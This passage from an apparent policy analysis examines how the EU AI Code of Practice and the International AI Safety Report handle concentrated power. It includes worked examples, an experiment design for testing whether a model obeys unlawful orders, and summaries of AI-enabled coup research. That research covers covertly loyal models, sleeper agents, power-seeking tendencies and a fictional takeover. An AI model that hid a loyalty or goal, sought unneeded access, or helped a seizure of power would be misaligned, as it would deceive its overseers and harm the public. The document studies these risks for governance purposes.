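The company stops considering any risk that fails the third step and treats the rest in nearly the same way as cyberattacks or biological weapons. It has to assess each one in full and may proceed only if the risk is acceptable. The main difference is that the company has to define "acceptable" for a specified risk using measurable tiers based on what the model can do, while for any other risk it may use different criteria if tiers don't suit. For example, it could decide that no hospital or bank should depend on its model without a tested alternative.

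So concentrated power could reach the top grade of the yardstick, a duty to reduce the risk, but only if the company itself first decides that the risk is systemic. It is a little unclear whether the company must consider that question. The final text's "will draw upon" is firmer than the "may" of November 2024 and the heading of the third draft's optional list, which covered risks "for potential consideration". A company might still leave concentrated power off its list by arguing that it can never meet the Act's definition. But it would be surprising if the drafters had offered an example that could never qualify, and they asked signatories to interpret the appendix in good faith.

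The Code is most reasonably read as requiring signatories to consider concentrated power but not to estimate it. That goes further than naming it (the first grade) but falls short of requiring an estimate (the third). The Code doesn't define concentrated power, so it doesn't meet the second grade.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is clearly better than any rival's. It expects 60% of the EU's banks to build on the model within two years, and someone on its risk team has added "concentration of power" to the list of risks.

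Appendix 1.2 divides the nature of a risk into essential and contributing characteristics. The three essential ones repeat the conditions in the Act's definition. This case easily meets two of them. A model that 60% of banks rely on has a significant impact on the EU market, and its effects can spread along the value chain. If the company forbids some use of its model, the ban applies to every product built on the model and to the banks that bought those products.

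The remaining condition is that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Suppose the company estimates that 45% of banks would have chosen its model even if it were no better than last year's, because it comes bundled with software they already use. Capability then accounts for only 15 of the 60 percentage points. The company could conclude that its dominance comes mostly from bundling and remove the risk from its list. It could equally conclude that the extra 15 points turn a strong competitor into a supplier that nobody can avoid. Samwald and colleagues repeat the Act's wording without choosing between these readings, so two risk teams could honestly disagree.

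Concentrated power fits five of the six contributing characteristics well. The risk grows with the model's capabilities and reach. It can set off other risks, for instance if the company uses its profits to influence its regulators. It is hard to reverse, because banks rebuild their software and retrain their staff around the model while rivals lose the revenue they need to catch up. Its impact is asymmetric, since a few executives can make a decision that affects most of a continent's banks. It fits the sixth characteristic, speed, poorly, because two years is slow compared with a cyberattack.

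None of these factors can make up for a missing essential characteristic. A company that has already attributed its dominance to bundling can therefore disregard irreversibility and asymmetric impact, the main reasons people worry about concentrated power.

The gap is widest for a takeover by insiders. Suppose executives seize power by using an unreleased model in place of human accomplices. Only a very capable model could fill that role, so the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. It could also be fast, irreversible and extremely asymmetric. But it involves no customers, so it is still hard to fit under the value chain condition. The glossary defines "use" of a model to include use by the signatory itself, which shows that the drafters had internal use in mind but doesn't solve this problem.

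The case for treating state surveillance as a systemic risk has a different weakness. A ministry may be able to read citizens' messages with a model well behind the best ones. If so, the developer of the best model can argue that the risk isn't specific to that model's capabilities. That argument is weaker if the model can do something older ones can't, such as following thousands of people's conversations over months and working out who is organising a protest.

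Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk. Some would help a company analyse its own power, including the number of business users and end-users, the company's release strategy, and the model's ability to automate AI research, which could turn a small lead over rivals into a large one. The list leaves out market share, the cost of switching suppliers, and who inside the company can secretly give the model orders. The list is expressly open-ended, so a company may add these, but it would have to identify them itself.

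### Power-seeking and lawlessness

All four versions list "power-seeking" as a source of risk. The term refers to a tendency of the model, not to concentration of power, and is listed beside resistance to having its goals changed. A model is power-seeking if, for example, it gives itself access to accounts that it doesn't need for its task. The term doesn't cover what the model's owner wants, so a perfectly obedient model would show no power-seeking in a company's tests, even while it helped the company to dominate a market or a president to get rid of the courts.

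"Lawlessness" is more useful here. The drafters added it to the list of model tendencies in December 2024 and kept it. A model is lawless if it acts without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in its position would have, or to the legally protected interests of the people it affects. This is the clearest place in the Code where obedience can count as a fault. For example, if a chief executive told an accountant to move money through front companies and delete the records, the accountant would be legally bound to refuse. A model that followed the same instructions would be lawless under this definition.

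It also suggests an experiment on concentration of power, and such experiments are otherwise hard to find. Testers could play a company's leaders and give the model 200 unlawful instructions and 100 lawful ones, then count how many unlawful ones it carries out and how many lawful ones it refuses. They should repeat the test on versions of the model with fewer safeguards, because a company's leaders may have access to those. The results would show how far the model could replace reluctant staff in an illegal seizure of power.

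The test would miss power that people gain lawfully, as most companies do when they come to dominate a market. It would also miss a government that changes the law before giving its orders. If a model refuses, its owner can usually retrain it.

Lawlessness also conflicts with another item on the same list, "misalignment with human intent". If the model refuses to delete the records, it goes against the intent of the person giving the order, and if it complies, it is lawless. The third draft treated misalignment with intent and misalignment with values as a single item. Samwald and colleagues separate them and give disregard for fundamental rights as an example of misalignment with values. They thus recognise that a model can do exactly what someone wants and still behave badly, but the list does not rank its items.

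The rest of the Code offers a few partial checks on a company's own leaders. Its security rules cover insider threats, but they are meant to prevent theft and unauthorised access, and a chief executive normally has authorised access. The rules on responsibility may help more, because a company can meet them by having a board committee or an independent body oversee its risk management. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that the company doesn't retaliate against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities. An employee who reported a planned takeover would fit this description only if the takeover counted as a systemic risk, which the company itself decides under Measure 2.1.

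The third draft went further in one respect by asking signatories to consider telling the AI Office when they put a very capable model into "significant internal use" without planning to sell it in the EU. The final text's commitments do not include that request. They do require companies to report how they have used a model internally, including to develop other models, but only when they place the model on the market.

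### What signatories have to disclose

Two kinds of document could show how a signatory has handled concentrated power. Its framework describes how it manages systemic risk in general, and its Model Report must describe how it identified risks of the types in Appendix 1.1 for a particular model. The AI Office receives both without redactions, unless national security law requires some in the Model Report. Signatories publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information from the summaries.

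If a company published a summary that discussed its own power, that would show outsiders it had considered the risk, but if the summary doesn't mention the subject, they can't tell whether the company skipped the risk or analysed it at length and rejected it. The Code requires the Model Report to describe how the company identified risks, but doesn't expressly require a reason for every risk the company discards.

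Frameworks are even less informative, since they need only describe the process at a high level. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared several companies' safety policies with the Code, using OpenAI's version from 15 April 2025 and Anthropic's from 14 May. Both came before the final text, and the draft then in circulation did not mention concentrated power, so neither document can show how its company interprets the example. Google DeepMind's version, from September, came after the final text.

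Companies also write such documents for other laws. Anthropic, for example, has published a framework for catastrophic risks under California's Senate Bill 53. A company that writes one document for both the EU and California has a reason to organise it around catastrophes, which would make a slow rise to market dominance easy to overlook.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how the phrase "concentration of power" can disappear in practice. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, based this template for developers mainly on the Code. In the version of 13 August 2025, the hypothetical company reviews risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, with concentration of power among the examples. The version of 18 November, which also draws on the California law, keeps the five types of risk but drops the examples, including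 concentration of power. Both versions describe the four specified risks in full.

METR does not present the template as its idea of a good framework, and may have just wanted a shorter text. A developer who follows the November version can still comply with the Code, because the Code's appendix continues to apply. But the template contains nothing to remind the risk team to include "concentration of power" in its list of risks.

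### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Such requests are milder than restricting a model or fining its provider, but they may be the Commission's most useful tool for addressing concentration of power. The AI Office could ask each signatory for the list it compiled under Measure 2.1 and its reasons for discarding anything on it. Signatories have already agreed to keep track of their key decisions on systemic risk and provide that information on request.

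The AI Office can also compare the answers, which no company can do. Suppose four providers each write, perhaps sincerely, that their customers could easily switch to one of the other three. If the same reports showed that only one of the four still offers a product suited to hospitals, the AI Office would know that hospitals have no alternative. However, the Code does not require the AI Office to make such comparisons.

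Following the Code does not prove that a company has complied with the Act. If a signatory discarded concentrated power as a risk at the third step, the AI Office could still argue that the Act required the company to assess it. But the AI Office would have to defend a broad reading of "specific to the high-impact capabilities", and the chairs' statement would support the signatory. The AI Office would have even less to rely on against a company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, because the example of concentrated power is in the Code and the Act's definition of systemic risk doesn't mention power.

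Measure 2.1 already contains an easier option. When signatories compile their lists, they must take into account relevant information that the AI Office sends them or makes public. The AI Office could publish a short notice that defined concentrated power and specified which facts it expects companies to consider, such as how many critical services depend on a model and how long each would need to switch. This would supply much of the missing definition without reopening the Code. Each company would still decide whether the risk was systemic, but it would have to decide about a risk that the AI Office had described.

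## The International AI Safety Report's three categories

A company that signs the Code of Practice must consider general research when it lists risks that might be systemic. The International AI Safety Report is an obvious source because it summarises that research for governments. The January 2025 edition has a chapter on market concentration, but the February 2026 edition does not.

### Three definitions

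Every edition of the International AI Safety Report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The glossary of the January 2025 edition defines malicious use as "employing AI to intentionally cause harm". A malfunction is a system's failure "to operate as intended by its developer or user", which leads to wrong or harmful output or to disruption. Systemic risks are "broader societal risks" of developing and deploying general-purpose AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models or systems".

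The report defines malicious use and malfunction by how a harm begins, but it defines systemic risk by who suffers the harm, namely society, and by what the risk does not come from. Bengio took most of the wording for systemic risk from a call for grant applications, the AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*. The institute, a UK government body that also hosts the report's secretariat, was describing an emerging research field that it wanted to fund. A loose description is fine for that purpose, but it is less useful for deciding which risks belong in a category.

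In 2026, Bengio and colleagues redefined systemic risks as those that result from "widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy". The new definition is better because it names a cause. But it omits "development", so it no longer clearly covers harms that arise while a company is building a model, such as copying books without permission to train it.

The 2025 and 2026 editions give different accounts of how the AI Act's use of "systemic risk" differs from the report's. The 2025 glossary quotes part of the Act's definition, including the condition that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. That condition makes market concentration hard to fit into the Act. The 2026 footnote omits the condition and says the Act uses the term for models that pose "risks of large-scale harm", a phrase that does not appear in Article 3(65).

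### What the systemic category contained

The list of systemic risks dates from the interim edition of May 2024, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). The January 2025 edition kept the list's six chapters with small changes to their titles, but the 2026 edition kept only one of them.

| Chapter under "systemic risks" | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
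|---|---|---|---|
| Labour market | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Global divide in AI research and development | Yes | Yes | No |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Environment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copyright | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human autonomy | No | No | Yes |

The new chapter on autonomy covers people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and make people trust a system's output without checking it. They also report that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness.

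### The 2025 chapter on market concentration

The International AI Safety Report defines market concentration as the degree to which a few companies control an industry, which reduces competition and gives those companies more control over prices and innovation. The first cause it gives is the cost of building a leading model, which requires specialised chips, scarce experts and very large datasets, many of which belong to established companies. It reproduces estimates that training costs rose from $930 for the first Transformer model in 2017 to about $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023.

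The chapter on the research divide gives some of the costs behind these sums. A top chip cost $20,000 to $30,000 in November 2024, and developers typically train a leading model on thousands or tens of thousands of them. A company that bought 10,000 chips at $25,000 each would spend $250 million before paying for staff or electricity.

Larger companies then gain further advantages. Suppose two companies each spend $300 million on a model, and one has 100 million users while the other has 5 million. To recover that money, the first needs $3 per user and the second needs $60. The larger company can therefore charge less, attract more users and increase its lead. It also collects more user data, which it can use to improve its next model.

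This argument applies best to the most advanced models. Bengio notes elsewhere in the same edition that the price of using AI of a given capability had dropped sharply. A firm that needs a model only to sort its email may soon have many cheap suppliers, even if hardly anyone can afford to build the best model. The chapter doesn't distinguish between customers like this and those who need the most advanced models.

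The International AI Safety Report also gives less evidence on market shares than its conclusion suggests. It says researchers still agreed that concentration was high, but the only market share in the chapter is for cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 67%. That figure is relevant because developers rent computing power from these companies, but it doesn't show how customers divide their spending among AI models.

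More recent figures, however, suggest that the market for models is not highly concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 paper on supply-chain chokepoints, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A market of ten equal companies scores 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, the largest provider had a 19% share and the index was about 1,150. The three big cloud companies, by contrast, still held 63% of their market.

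OpenRouter's figures probably make the model market look more open than it is. Developers use a routing service because it makes switching easy, so its customers are unusually free to leave a supplier. A hospital that has built its records software around one model can't switch as easily. Still, the figures are a good reason to doubt that concentration among model developers is as settled as the 2025 chapter implies. The evidence that cloud computing is concentrated is much stronger.

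### Shared failures and concentrated decisions

The International AI Safety Report describes two harms that could follow from market concentration. One is that a few companies will probably dominate decisions about developing and deploying AI that affect everyone else. The other is that hospitals, banks and government agencies may all depend on the same model, so that a single bug or security flaw disrupts them all at the same time.

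The interim edition by Bengio gave more specific examples of shared failure. An attacker could flood a widely used AI service with requests and disrupt public infrastructure that relies on it. Several banks using the same model might make similar choices at the same time and destabilise a market. The bank example closely resembles common exposure in finance, and it doesn't require the model to malfunction, because even sound advice to sell can cause a crash if every bank gets it at once.

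Most of the rest of the 2025 chapter is about failures. According to Bengio, the main evidence gap is that researchers have no established way to model how one AI system's failure would spread through society. They have begun to measure the reliability of AI systems, but their methods are few and not widely used. The chapter lists no comparable gap about power, such as how to measure whether customers could switch suppliers or what a dominant company could make them accept.

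The remedies have the same emphasis. Bengio suggests technical standards, audits and reporting requirements, and warns that they are costly and complex. These measures might make a dominant model less likely to fail, but they would not reduce dependence on it.

The main difficulty the chapter raises for policymakers is that AI development needs so much capital that it favours a few very large companies. Helping smaller ones can backfire. If a government gives a start-up €50 million and the start-up does well, a dominant company may buy it. The public would then have paid to strengthen the company it hoped to challenge. Competition authorities can block some of these purchases, but the chapter does not discuss merger control, perhaps because Bengio chose not to recommend policies.

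### How far the report deals with political power

One sentence in the 2025 chapter clearly concerns political power. In it, Bengio warns of the potential malicious use of AI for "manipulation, persuasion, censorship and control by a few companies or governments". The interim edition had almost the same sentence, without the word "censorship".

The January 2025 text is weaker than the interim edition on centralised decision-making. In the interim edition, Bengio called market concentration particularly concerning because AI could bring "greater centralisation of decision-making in a few companies than ever before". That could include decisions about credit, medical treatment or news. The corresponding passage in January 2025 says that a few companies will likely dominate decisions about AI itself, and that a single model could influence decisions across many organisations. It omits the historical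 comparison.

The sentence about censorship describes it as malicious use, although it appears in a chapter in the systemic category. The four chapters on malicious use cover fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. None of them is about state repression or a seizure of power. The 2025 edition therefore mentions the concern but gives readers little help in judging how likely it is or how it would happen.

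This is surprising because the same edition treats the matter as potentially very serious. In the chapter on loss of control, Bengio writes that AI could have catastrophic consequences even if people never lose control of it, and refers readers to the chapters on malicious use and market concentration. The market concentration chapter discusses outages and unaccountable companies, but doesn't explain how either would become a catastrophe.

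Some other chapters discuss power under different headings. The labour chapter describes how employers use AI to assign tasks, monitor productivity and evaluate staff, often without testing the systems properly, and presents this as a risk to workers' autonomy and well-being. According to the chapter on the research divide, poorer countries could come to depend on a few richer ones. In 2023, developers in the United States made 56% of notable general-purpose models, and researchers elsewhere often had to rely on American or Chinese companies for computing power and for models they could adapt.

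That dependence on a few countries appears to have grown. *Artificial Intelligence* calculates the same concentration index for the nationality of the organisations that produce leading models, and finds that it rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models released up to July. A customer choosing an individual model may still have a dozen suppliers, but nearly all of them are subject to one of two governments.

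The 2025 International AI Safety Report names and defines market concentration, but gives no threshold for when a market is too concentrated. It names state control but does not define it. The chapter does not describe a takeover by insiders.

### Why the 2026 edition is narrower

Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the report after extensive consultation to focus on "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argue that a careful summary of these risks is most useful to policymakers because scientific understanding of them is most limited. They also say a narrower report would complement the work of other bodies that study AI's wider effects, including the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In support, they cite the Bletchley Declaration, which singled out safety risks at the frontier.

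Neither the wish to avoid duplication, though reasonable, nor the limits of what one report can cover clearly explains why the report dropped market concentration but kept labour markets. The 2025 edition attributed concentration largely to the cost of building frontier models, so the risk is closely tied to frontier AI. It also found little research on how to predict or prevent single points of failure. If thin evidence is a reason to include a subject, that was a good reason to keep market concentration.

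According to a footnote, the 2025 edition "also addressed issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". The footnote doesn't mention market concentration or the global research divide, the two missing chapters most directly concerned with who controls the technology. The list gives only examples, so the omission doesn't prove that anyone debated those two chapters and rejected them, but readers won't learn from the footnote that the chapters are gone.

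The 2026 edition still mentions power concentration in a foreword, where Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, writes that the edition reviews wider impacts on "labour markets, human autonomy and concentration of power". The first two are the chapters in the systemic category, but no chapter or section heading matches the third, and the executive summary doesn't mention it. Vaishnaw may have been working from an earlier outline or thinking of scattered passages.

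The writing group for 2026 included Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation. They had written in 2025 about how a small group could use AI to seize power, so a lack of expertise does not explain the missing chapter.

The two updates between the editions had already moved towards technical subjects. The October 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), covers advances in AI capabilities, and its foreword highlights the consequences for biological risks, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems. The November update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), covers technical and other methods of managing risk. Updates are meant to report recent changes, so their subjects are weak evidence of what their writers thought was important in the long run.

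### A kind of risk or a remainder

In the first two editions, the systemic category seems to consist mostly of risks that didn't fit elsewhere, though some, such as certain privacy risks, did. Bengio lists several ways AI can violate privacy. A model may accidentally reveal sensitive information from its training data, which is a malfunction, or a criminal may use AI to work out someone's secrets, which is malicious use. Both can happen with a single model and a single victim, so neither requires AI to be in wide use.

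Copyright is a similar case. A developer that trains a model on stolen books infringes their authors' rights whether or not other developers do the same. The combined effect on writers' incomes may be a broad social harm, but the developer is clearly responsible for its own infringement.

The boundaries between the categories are still unclear in 2026. Bengio and colleagues place manipulation under malicious use, but the manipulation chapter also covers unintended effects, such as psychological dependence on companion apps that developers have optimised to keep users engaged. The autonomy chapter, under systemic risks, also covers companion apps.

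The 2026 definition describes a recognisable kind of risk. Millions of people can lose jobs, or get out of the habit of thinking for themselves, because AI products work well and are widely used. But widespread deployment also causes shared outages at hospitals that all use the same model, and much of AI's electricity consumption. The definition therefore can't explain why the category shrank to two chapters, which owes more to the decision to concentrate on the frontier.

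The report's systemic risks only partly match structural risk. Labour market risks clearly pass Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test. Suppose 49 of 50 call-centre firms replace their staff with AI. If the last firm keeps its 400 employees, it will probably lose contracts to cheaper rivals, and most of the industry's jobs will disappear anyway. Copyright risks pass less clearly, because a developer can stop its own infringements by paying for licences, even if competition makes that unattractive.

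The interim edition's clearest structural argument is outside the systemic category. Bengio discusses competition between developers under "cross-cutting societal risk factors", meaning conditions that make several other risks more likely or more severe. Because the company with the best model may quickly win a large share of the market, developers have a reason to release models early and spend less on safety. Bengio adds that countries could compete in the same way by offering AI companies lax regulation.

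This is very close to the 2019 argument, and arguably applies it better than a separate category would. It fits Clarke and Whittlestone's view that incentives can contribute to any risk, but readers who look only at the list of risks will miss it. Later editions moved such pressures into their chapters on managing risk. In the 2026 edition, for example, Bengio and colleagues mention that the pace of development can push companies to put speed before safety, and treat this as an institutional challenge.

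The report's remedies also suit the first two categories better than they suit systemic risks. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response from the field of system safety, praises the January 2025 edition for pointing out problems in the dominant approaches to AI safety but objects to the technical framing of the subject. The objection is strongest for systemic risks, since neither limits on access nor better training would reduce a company's market share. Bengio had acknowledged in the interim edition that political, legal and social measures were just as important as technical ones, but had left them out of scope.

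The 2026 edition adds a section on societal resilience, which covers ways to absorb and recover from shocks, such as strengthening critical infrastructure. Such measures could help a hospital get through an outage but would do little to reduce its supplier's power over it.

### People who worked on both the report and the Code

Yoshua Bengio chaired every edition of the report and the working group on technical risk mitigation for the EU's Code of Practice. Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair of the same working group, was lead writer of the report's first two editions and an adviser to its chair for the third. Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser on all three editions, chaired the Code's working group on internal risk management and governance. The European AI Office had a representative on the advisory panel for the January 2025 edition.

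The two projects also overlapped in time. Work on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024, between the first and second drafts of the Code. The second draft included single points of failure from reliance on a few models, a concern that the interim edition had described seven months earlier. The idea plausibly passed from the report to the Code through people who worked on both, though it could also have come from Hugging Face's comments.

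The final Code named concentration of power in July 2025, but the Safety Report published seven months later no longer had a chapter on market concentration. Having some members in common evidently did not lead the two groups to the same position. Both documents had many other contributors, and the Code's drafters also had to work within the Act.

The change may still affect how companies apply the Code. A signatory that wants to leave concentrated power off its list of risks could point out that the latest international review of frontier risks has no chapter on it. That would be a poor argument, because Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the report's scope and don't say the omitted risks had become smaller. But a company whose risk team has read only the new edition could make it sincerely.

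### Where the categories spread, and an alternative

Governments have repeated the three-way division in their own publications. The Australian government's summary of the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues lists malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its only example of a systemic risk is the labour market, and it does not connect the term with the power of AI companies.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, is mainly about governing the most advanced models. It draws policy principles from research and summarises its approach as "trust but verify". Its first-named author, Rishi Bommasani, had also helped to write the Safety Report. The two reports share a focus on advanced models and some expertise, but this is weaker evidence of influence than shared categories would be.

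Other researchers classify risks by subject, which gives concentrated power its own category. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants give their judgements over several rounds and see one another's responses in between. Its category "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" covers power and resources that AI concentrates in certain groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful systems.

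This category doesn't depend on whether anyone meant harm or a system failed, so it can include a lawful monopoly, a surveillance state and a coup. Its weakness is that it combines power with inequality. A company could share its profits generously and still decide what a whole country's banks may do with AI, and the definition would capture only part of the problem.

The participants' comments also show how easily people substitute wealth for power. One participant said that ten companies, most of them now AI companies, make up 38% of the value of the S&P 500 index of large US firms, and called this "fairly conclusive" evidence. Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn, so they are at best indirect evidence of its power over customers or governments. A more relevant comment was that the mitigations considered in the study "target safety, not competition".

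## Five cases under each definition

The four definitions of risk classify the same events differently. Of the five hypothetical cases below, only the second involves an AI system that goes wrong.

1. AI analysis of sensor data makes missile submarines findable, which raises the pressure to strike first.
2. A flaw in one widely used model disables many services at once.
3. A firm gains lasting dominance lawfully, because it becomes more efficient as it grows.
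4. A leader uses obedient models to replace the officials and soldiers whose refusal could stop a seizure of power.
5. Competing organisations hand decisions to AI step by step until people have little influence.

| Case | One-agent (structural) test | Financial sense | Article 3(65) of the AI Act | Safety Report, 2026 | Does it concentrate power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findable submarines | Passes | No | Probably not | No clear category | No |
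| Flaw in a shared model | The dependence passes, the flaw doesn't | Yes | Probably | Malfunction and systemic | No |
| Lawful dominance | Passes until one firm has won | No | Disputed | Systemic by definition, but no chapter | Yes |
| Seizure of power | The attempt fails, its preconditions pass | Partly | Doubtful | Malicious use, if the leader intends harm | Yes |
| Gradual handover to AI | Passes | No | Possibly | Systemic | Only if some people keep control |

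### Submarines and shared models

Suppose a state has four missile submarines at sea and can retaliate as long as one survives. If a rival has a 10% chance of finding each submarine, and the chances are independent, it has a 0.01% chance of finding all four. If better tracking raises the 10% to 90%, the chance of finding all four rises to about 66%. A single tracking method would probably find all of them or none, so the real chance would be higher in both cases. Better tracking gives the state a reason to fire before it loses its submarines, and the rival a reason to strike before the state fires.

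A calm leader on one side changes little, because the other side can't verify that the leader is calm. The case therefore passes the one-agent test if several states could build the tracker. If only one state could, that state could remove the risk by not building it.

The main objection is that such tracking may never work well enough, a question Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open. Navies could also respond with decoys or quieter vessels. But a government that wrongly believed its submarines could be found would feel the same pressure.

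First-strike pressure resembles a bank run, in which people withdraw their money because they expect others to. But it isn't systemic in the financial sense, because no part of the system has to fail before the war starts. The tracker would probably be specialist software, whereas Article 3(65) and the Safety Report both concern general-purpose AI. The AI Act also excludes exclusively military systems. The main example in the 2019 article therefore falls largely outside both official documents.

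The shared model fits the financial sense much better. Suppose 100 hospitals each lose their triage software on 1% of days. If every hospital has a different supplier, about one of them loses its software on a typical day and can send patients to its neighbours. If all 100 use the same model, the average number of outages is the same, but they all happen on the same days, when no hospital can take another's patients.

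A more careful engineer could have prevented the flaw, so it is an ordinary accident. The hospitals' dependence on a shared model is structural, because if one hospital changes supplier, the other 99 still fail together. A large supplier might be able to afford better maintenance. If its model failed on only 0.1% of days, the hospitals would have a tenth as many outages, which explains why each would choose the shared model, but all 100 would still go down on the same day.

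A shared flaw can also do harm without an outage. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture" in military command. Officers who rely on the same models judge situations more alike, so there is less chance that one of them will notice what the models miss.

The outage meets most of the AI Act's definition, since it spreads along the value chain and clearly affects the market. But it may not be specific to high-impact capabilities, because a mediocre model that everyone used could fail in the same way. In the Safety Report's terms, its cause makes it a malfunction, and its dependence on widespread use makes it a systemic risk. Nobody gains power from it, and the supplier will probably lose customers. A rule could therefore deal thoroughly with systemic risk in the financial sense without addressing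 concentrated power.

### Dominance that breaks no law

If the leading company in a market with strong returns to scale held back, a rival with similar costs would probably take its place. The market would be about as concentrated, with a different leader, so the case passes the one-agent test. Once one company has won, the case arguably fails the test, because that company could reduce the risk alone by licensing its model to competitors. Regulators are most likely to notice the problem at this later stage, when it looks like one firm's conduct.

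Economic dominance can become political power without anyone planning it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* calls this an unintentional seizure of power. This happens when a government comes to depend on a company's systems for critical strategic operations, and the company or the people who control those systems gain political power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a leading company or country could make a temporary advantage permanent by being first to exploit new sources of power.

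Such a lead may not last, and market shares on OpenRouter suggest that developers with easy access to many models spread their business widely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also argues that the consequences of concentration depend on accountability, on whether people can contest decisions, and on institutional constraints. A supplier is less dangerous if a regulator can reverse its price rises than if it answers to nobody. This is right, but dependence can weaken those constraints. For example, a health ministry will hesitate to fine a supplier that its hospitals can't run without.

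A supplier can be dominant without ever having an outage, so its dominance is not systemic in the financial sense. Whether Article 3(65) covers dominance depends on how much of it comes from capability and whether dependence counts as a harm. The Safety Report's 2026 definition of systemic risk could include it, but that edition has no chapter on the subject.

### A coup with few accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. They identify three things that would make a coup easier.

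The most basic case is an AI workforce that is loyal to one person and replaces people who might refuse orders. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 100 officers, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all 100 comply is about 0.6%. If obedient machines replace 90 of them, it rises to about 60%. Real officers influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but replacing most of the people who could refuse would still make full compliance much more likely. Strikes also lose their force if machines can do the strikers' jobs.

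Loyalty can also be secret. A chief executive whose AI systems do the company's research could tell them to make the next generation covertly loyal. That generation would pass the loyalty to its successors, and the armed forces would eventually buy systems with a hidden allegiance. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. Those experiments show that a model can conceal an aim, but not that the aim would survive several generations of retraining and military testing.

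The remaining factor is exclusive access. Once AI can do AI research better than people, the leading project could pull far ahead of its rivals, and a few insiders might have millions of highly capable systems to plan, hack and design weapons for them. They might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

A short fictional story in the report combines all three. Nathan Reeves, the head of a US government AI project, replaces its researchers with systems that answer only to Reeves. Reeves fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so Reeves has those systems build a secret loyalty into every later model. Outside testers can't find it, and the military deploys the models in drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House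 and takes power, promising "a more rational governance structure".

This looks like misuse because there would have been no coup if Reeves had decided against it, but its success also depended on the army having already replaced soldiers with machines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect competition to push armies into doing this without adequate safeguards. No single government could easily end that competition. An honest director in Reeves's place would leave the same machines to a successor. If one director in 20 would attempt a coup, the chance that at least one of ten directors does so is about 40%.

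Whether the coup even counts as misuse depends on the definition. The Safety Report requires an intention to cause harm, but Reeves believes the coup will prevent harm.

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) connects this case with the shared model. A single illegal order can't now turn a whole army, because officers and soldiers are expected to use their own judgement in a few narrow circumstances. If machines replace them, one hack, one insider or one misaligned system could turn a decisive share of the force. The army would have a single point of failure much like the hospitals', except that after the failure the army would keep operating, but for someone else.

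Torges proposes safeguards borrowed from nuclear command. Armies could authenticate orders, limit how much of the force any one part of the network can reach, and require more than one party to approve the use of force. Systems could also refuse clearly illegal orders. Commanders have good reason to accept authentication and limits on reach, which protect their own control. They often resist checks on their own orders, and those checks usually can't be introduced without their agreement. An army that treated the problem only as a matter of system security would therefore probably adopt the safeguards that do least to constrain its own leaders.

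The AI Act's definition of systemic risk fits the coup case poorly because an unreleased model has no value chain through which harm could spread, and the Act exempts purely military systems.

### Objections to the coup scenario

Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. The paper is about rogue AI, which starts without an army. Its argument applies fairly well to a company executive, but less well to a president, who already commands the forces and only needs them to obey.

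Rulers have a motive to replace their subordinates with AI. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains that dictators have usually preferred loyal but mediocre subordinates, because capable ones are better placed to overthrow them. As a result, their states are badly run. AI could let a dictator watch subordinates more closely or do without them. But Gunitsky begins with a fable by Stanisław Lem in which a paranoid king has himself extended into every corner of his capital, so that nobody is left to betray him, and then his own dreams conspire against him. A ruler who replaced every official with AI would still depend on the AI's loyalty.

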